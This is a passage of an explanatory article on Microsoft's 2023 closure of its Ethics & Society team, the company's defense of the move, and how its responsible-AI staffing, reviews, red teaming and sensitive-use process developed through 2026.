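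A longer delay was much less likely, whatever the team's size. Microsoft had gone ahead despite OpenAI's advice, and the launch soon looked like a success by the measures Microsoft's executives cared about. In early March, the company announced that Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch.

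## The end of the team and the move to product teams

### The seven who stayed

The roughly seven people left in Ethics & Society said the smaller team made it hard to carry out their ambitious plans, Platformer reported. Much of their work that winter was on the Bing chatbot. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article, describes them joining daily meetings with the Bing team as it rushed to launch.

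In one way, this was the arrangement Montgomery had promised in October, with ethics specialists working closely with a product team. But seven people meeting with one product team every day had little time for any other, and Nadella was pushing all of Microsoft's product teams to adopt AI.

Montgomery emailed the seven in December 2022 to say that their work was still vital and that other teams "will also need our help." This fits poorly with his account in October, because if the product teams were taking over the work, they should have needed less help from the center. He may have expected the handover to take a while. Either way, he was offering a very small team's help to more products, and no public source mentions any plan to enlarge it.

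After Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023, the team recorded three remaining concerns: users could rely on it too much, believe its wrong answers, or mistake it for a human, since it called itself "I" and used emojis. The last would have been the easiest to address, because Microsoft could have changed how the chatbot talked. It's not publicly known what the Bing team did about any of them.

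Microsoft wrote rules on some of this about three years later. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for AI systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Product teams must use techniques that prevent the system from acting like a person and set limits that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it. Microsoft doesn't credit Ethics & Society, and many other people had raised the same worry by then, but the team had identified a real problem within weeks of the launch.

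### The closure

On March 6, 2023, the remaining employees were told to join a video call at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time for a "business critical update" from Montgomery. On the call they learned that Microsoft was eliminating their team. The New York Times dates the layoff to mid-March, when Platformer first reported it.

Popular Science noted that Microsoft was then cutting about 10,000 jobs, roughly 5 percent of its workforce. The team's seven jobs were a tiny part of that. The wider layoffs may have made the team easier to close, but they don't explain why Microsoft chose this team.

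Members of the team told Platformer that the reorganization happened because, as Microsoft concentrated on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals, its leaders lost interest in the long-term thinking the team specialized in. They also said they had generally tried to support product development.

In an internal email the same month, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks." Nothing suggests that Schillace had a part in closing the team. His argument works for some defects, such as the long conversations that Microsoft cut short within weeks of the Bing launch, but less well for harms that a later update can't undo, such as a user acting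 on a wrong answer about a medicine.

One employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of Microsoft's AI products. The employee said the worst part was that "we've exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk."

### Microsoft's defense

In its statement to Platformer, Microsoft said it was committed to developing AI safely and responsibly, and was doing so by investing in "people, processes, and partnerships." It said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. It thanked Ethics & Society for "trailblazing work." The company also told Platformer that its overall spending on responsible AI was rising despite the layoffs.

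A spokesperson gave Fortune a similar answer, adding that investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective." The spokesperson said the Office of Responsible AI had grown too, and that it helped the whole company with tasks such as reviewing sensitive uses.

Neither statement included a headcount. The six-year comparison was also a weak answer to questions about a recent cut, because Microsoft had barely begun its responsible AI work six years earlier. It could have reduced the staff considerably since 2020 and still have had more people than at the start.

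Crampton wrote in her May 2023 post for Microsoft that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The others had it as "a core part of their jobs." They worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions. She said the company's leaders had committed to hiring more people, moving more existing staff to full-time responsible AI work, and training others.

She also defended the structure, arguing that no single team or discipline could do the job. She said Microsoft had therefore put a senior leader in charge of responsible AI in each core business group and was training a large network of champions.

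She was right that a team of seven, or even thirty, couldn't look after every AI product at Microsoft. But Ethics & Society never had to do that alone, because it worked alongside the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether Committee. Its former members regretted losing the connection it made between the company's rules and particular products. Microsoft could have kept that connection while spreading responsibility across the company.

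Crampton's comparison with security supports such a mix, because Microsoft embeds security work in product teams but keeps strong central oversight. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) explains that product teams must examine their own software for security threats, while central engineering teams and a separate security group check that they follow the rules.

### Former employees and outside experts

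The former employees mainly objected that product teams often didn't know how to apply the principles without help. They had just lost their jobs or seen colleagues lose theirs, which gave them a reason to stress how much the company needed them, but Microsoft had found much the same problem when it tried out the first version of the Responsible AI Standard. The more detailed version of June 2022 may have reduced the problem by the time the team closed.

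Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft didn't consistently enforce the Office of Responsible AI's guidelines and that people didn't consistently follow them. Advisers like those in Ethics & Society can't do much about a manager who knowingly ignores a rule, though they can help an engineer who doesn't understand it. Crampton told the newspaper that six years of work on AI ethics had let Microsoft "move nimbly and thoughtfully."

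Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Fortune that when she visited Microsoft several years earlier, she found it had spread ethical principles throughout the organization. She believed the company had wanted to be "on the right side this time," but she thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

Duri Long, an assistant professor at Northwestern University who studies how people interact with AI, told Popular Science that the timing concerned her because Microsoft was putting new and poorly understood technology into Bing and other services. She called dedicated ethics teams "vital to the responsible development of any technology."

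Long and Bryson both reacted within days of the news, and neither claimed to know how the new arrangement worked. Long made a general point about ethics teams. Bryson accepted that embedding had value and doubted only that it would last without a central team. Microsoft has since enlarged several central teams, so her prediction hasn't been properly tested.

### What a head count can show

Head count is a rough measure of how much work a company is paying for. Microsoft couldn't have examined its products with only five people working on responsible AI, so the figure of nearly 350 is some evidence that it had the staff to do so. But about 220 of those people had other duties. Together they did the work of 44 full-time employees if each spent one day a week on responsible AI, or 110 if each spent half the week on it. Crampton didn't say how they divided their time.

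The total also barely reflects the changes that critics objected to. A user researcher who moved from Ethics & Society to a design team in October 2022 would still count if responsible AI remained a core part of the job, even with a different manager and perhaps less freedom to object. The March closure removed only seven people, about 2 percent of the total.

Specialists' influence depends less on how many of them there are than on when they see a product, what information they get, and whether anyone has to act on their advice. Google, for example, still had a review team when it released its chatbot Bard. In March 2023, two reviewers in Jen Gennai's group recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether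 to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added further risks. Google released Bard to some users on March 21. By either account, the reviewers had no power to stop the release, and a larger team wouldn't have had that power either.

A better measure would be the number of products that specialists changed, delayed or stopped, together with the number of times managers overruled them.

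### The staff after 2023

Microsoft kept at least part of Crampton's promise. By the end of 2023, more than 400 people at the company worked on responsible AI. More than half of them, or at least 200, did so full time, up from 129 in May. The total grew by only about 60, so if Microsoft counted the same way both times, some people who had been dividing their time probably switched to responsible AI entirely.

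Some of the growth was in the product groups. Microsoft had more than 140 Responsible AI Champions, over 50 of whom had joined in 2023. But the company said it had added full-time employees in central infrastructure for responsible AI, red teaming, and checking whether products were ready to launch. Microsoft was expanding other central teams little more than a year after Montgomery described a hub that was giving up its responsibilities.

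The governance sections of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* and the 2026 report describe people's roles but give no new staff total, so it's hard to judge whether staffing has kept up with the number of products.

### The structure in 2026

The Responsible AI Council still heads the program and meets every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the other parts of the business, and each is accountable for how their group follows the company's policies. Below them, division leads run the process and keep the vice presidents informed, and the champions still work inside the product groups. A committee of Microsoft's board receives regular updates.

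Smith and Scott still lead the council. Scott, whose demands for speed Montgomery cited in 2022, is now executive vice president of AI as well as chief technology officer. He has the authority to make product groups comply, which an adviser like Mira Lane never had, but he also has a strong interest in releasing products. The vice presidents from engineering are presumably in a similar position, since they have their own products to ship.

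Several functions remain centralized. The AI Red Team, which works independently of the product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Other central staff measure how often AI systems produce harmful output, and the Office of Responsible AI runs the sensitive-use reviews. Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, helps write baseline requirements for the teams that build AI, according to UW Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026).

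The closest successor to Ethics & Society may be the Emerging Technologies program, which the Office of Responsible AI launched in 2025. Its staff look at new capabilities, such as AI that remembers its users or operates a computer for them, and advise product teams on risks that Microsoft has no formal policy for yet. Members of Ethics & Society said they had also written rules where none existed. But the new program belongs to the office that sets company policy, whereas Ethics & Society was part of an engineering organization.

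### What the product teams look for

Product teams now do some of the work that Ethics & Society used to do. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions using a person's own records, the product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI to identify its risks. One risk was that people leave out important details. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to something serious. So the team designed the service to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and the team did research with users from different social and economic backgrounds.

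Supporters of embedded staff hope for this kind of early, detailed attention. But Microsoft itself chose the example, and a health product would get unusual scrutiny under almost any system.

Another of Microsoft's examples is less encouraging. Ethics & Society had warned in 2022 that Bing Image Creator could hurt artists by copying their work. In 2026, Microsoft described how it tested MAI-Image-2, its own model, which it added to the same tool. The developers focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They tested the model in several stages and made the filters for images of children stricter, even though this blocked some harmless pictures. They didn't list artists' livelihoods among the main risks. Microsoft may deal with artists' concerns elsewhere, for instance through its copyright lawyers. But the omission fits the pattern Ahlawat and colleagues found, because an image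 generator can hurt artists even when it works perfectly for its users.

### Reviews and refusals

Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Teams had submitted just over 1,300 in all of 2024. The newer figure averages about ten per working day, so most products can't have received the months of attention that Ethics & Society gave to a single project. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and an automated system then selects the requirements that apply to their product. Microsoft can cover far more products this way than a team of thirty could, but it could miss a harm that the questions don't cover.

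Over the same twelve months, Microsoft also handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30 percent involved AI agents or other systems that act with some independence. These cases get a closer review. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, went through one, and its developers made it ask for the user's approval before sending or changing anything the user hasn't already authorized.

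In its chapter on releases, Microsoft doesn't disclose how many products its reviewers delayed or refused. Some of its rules require refusal. For example, if Microsoft wants to use another company's AI application in a way that falls into one of its restricted categories, that use "cannot proceed." The company has also described individual refusals, such as the police request to use facial recognition in traffic stops, so it could presumably count them.
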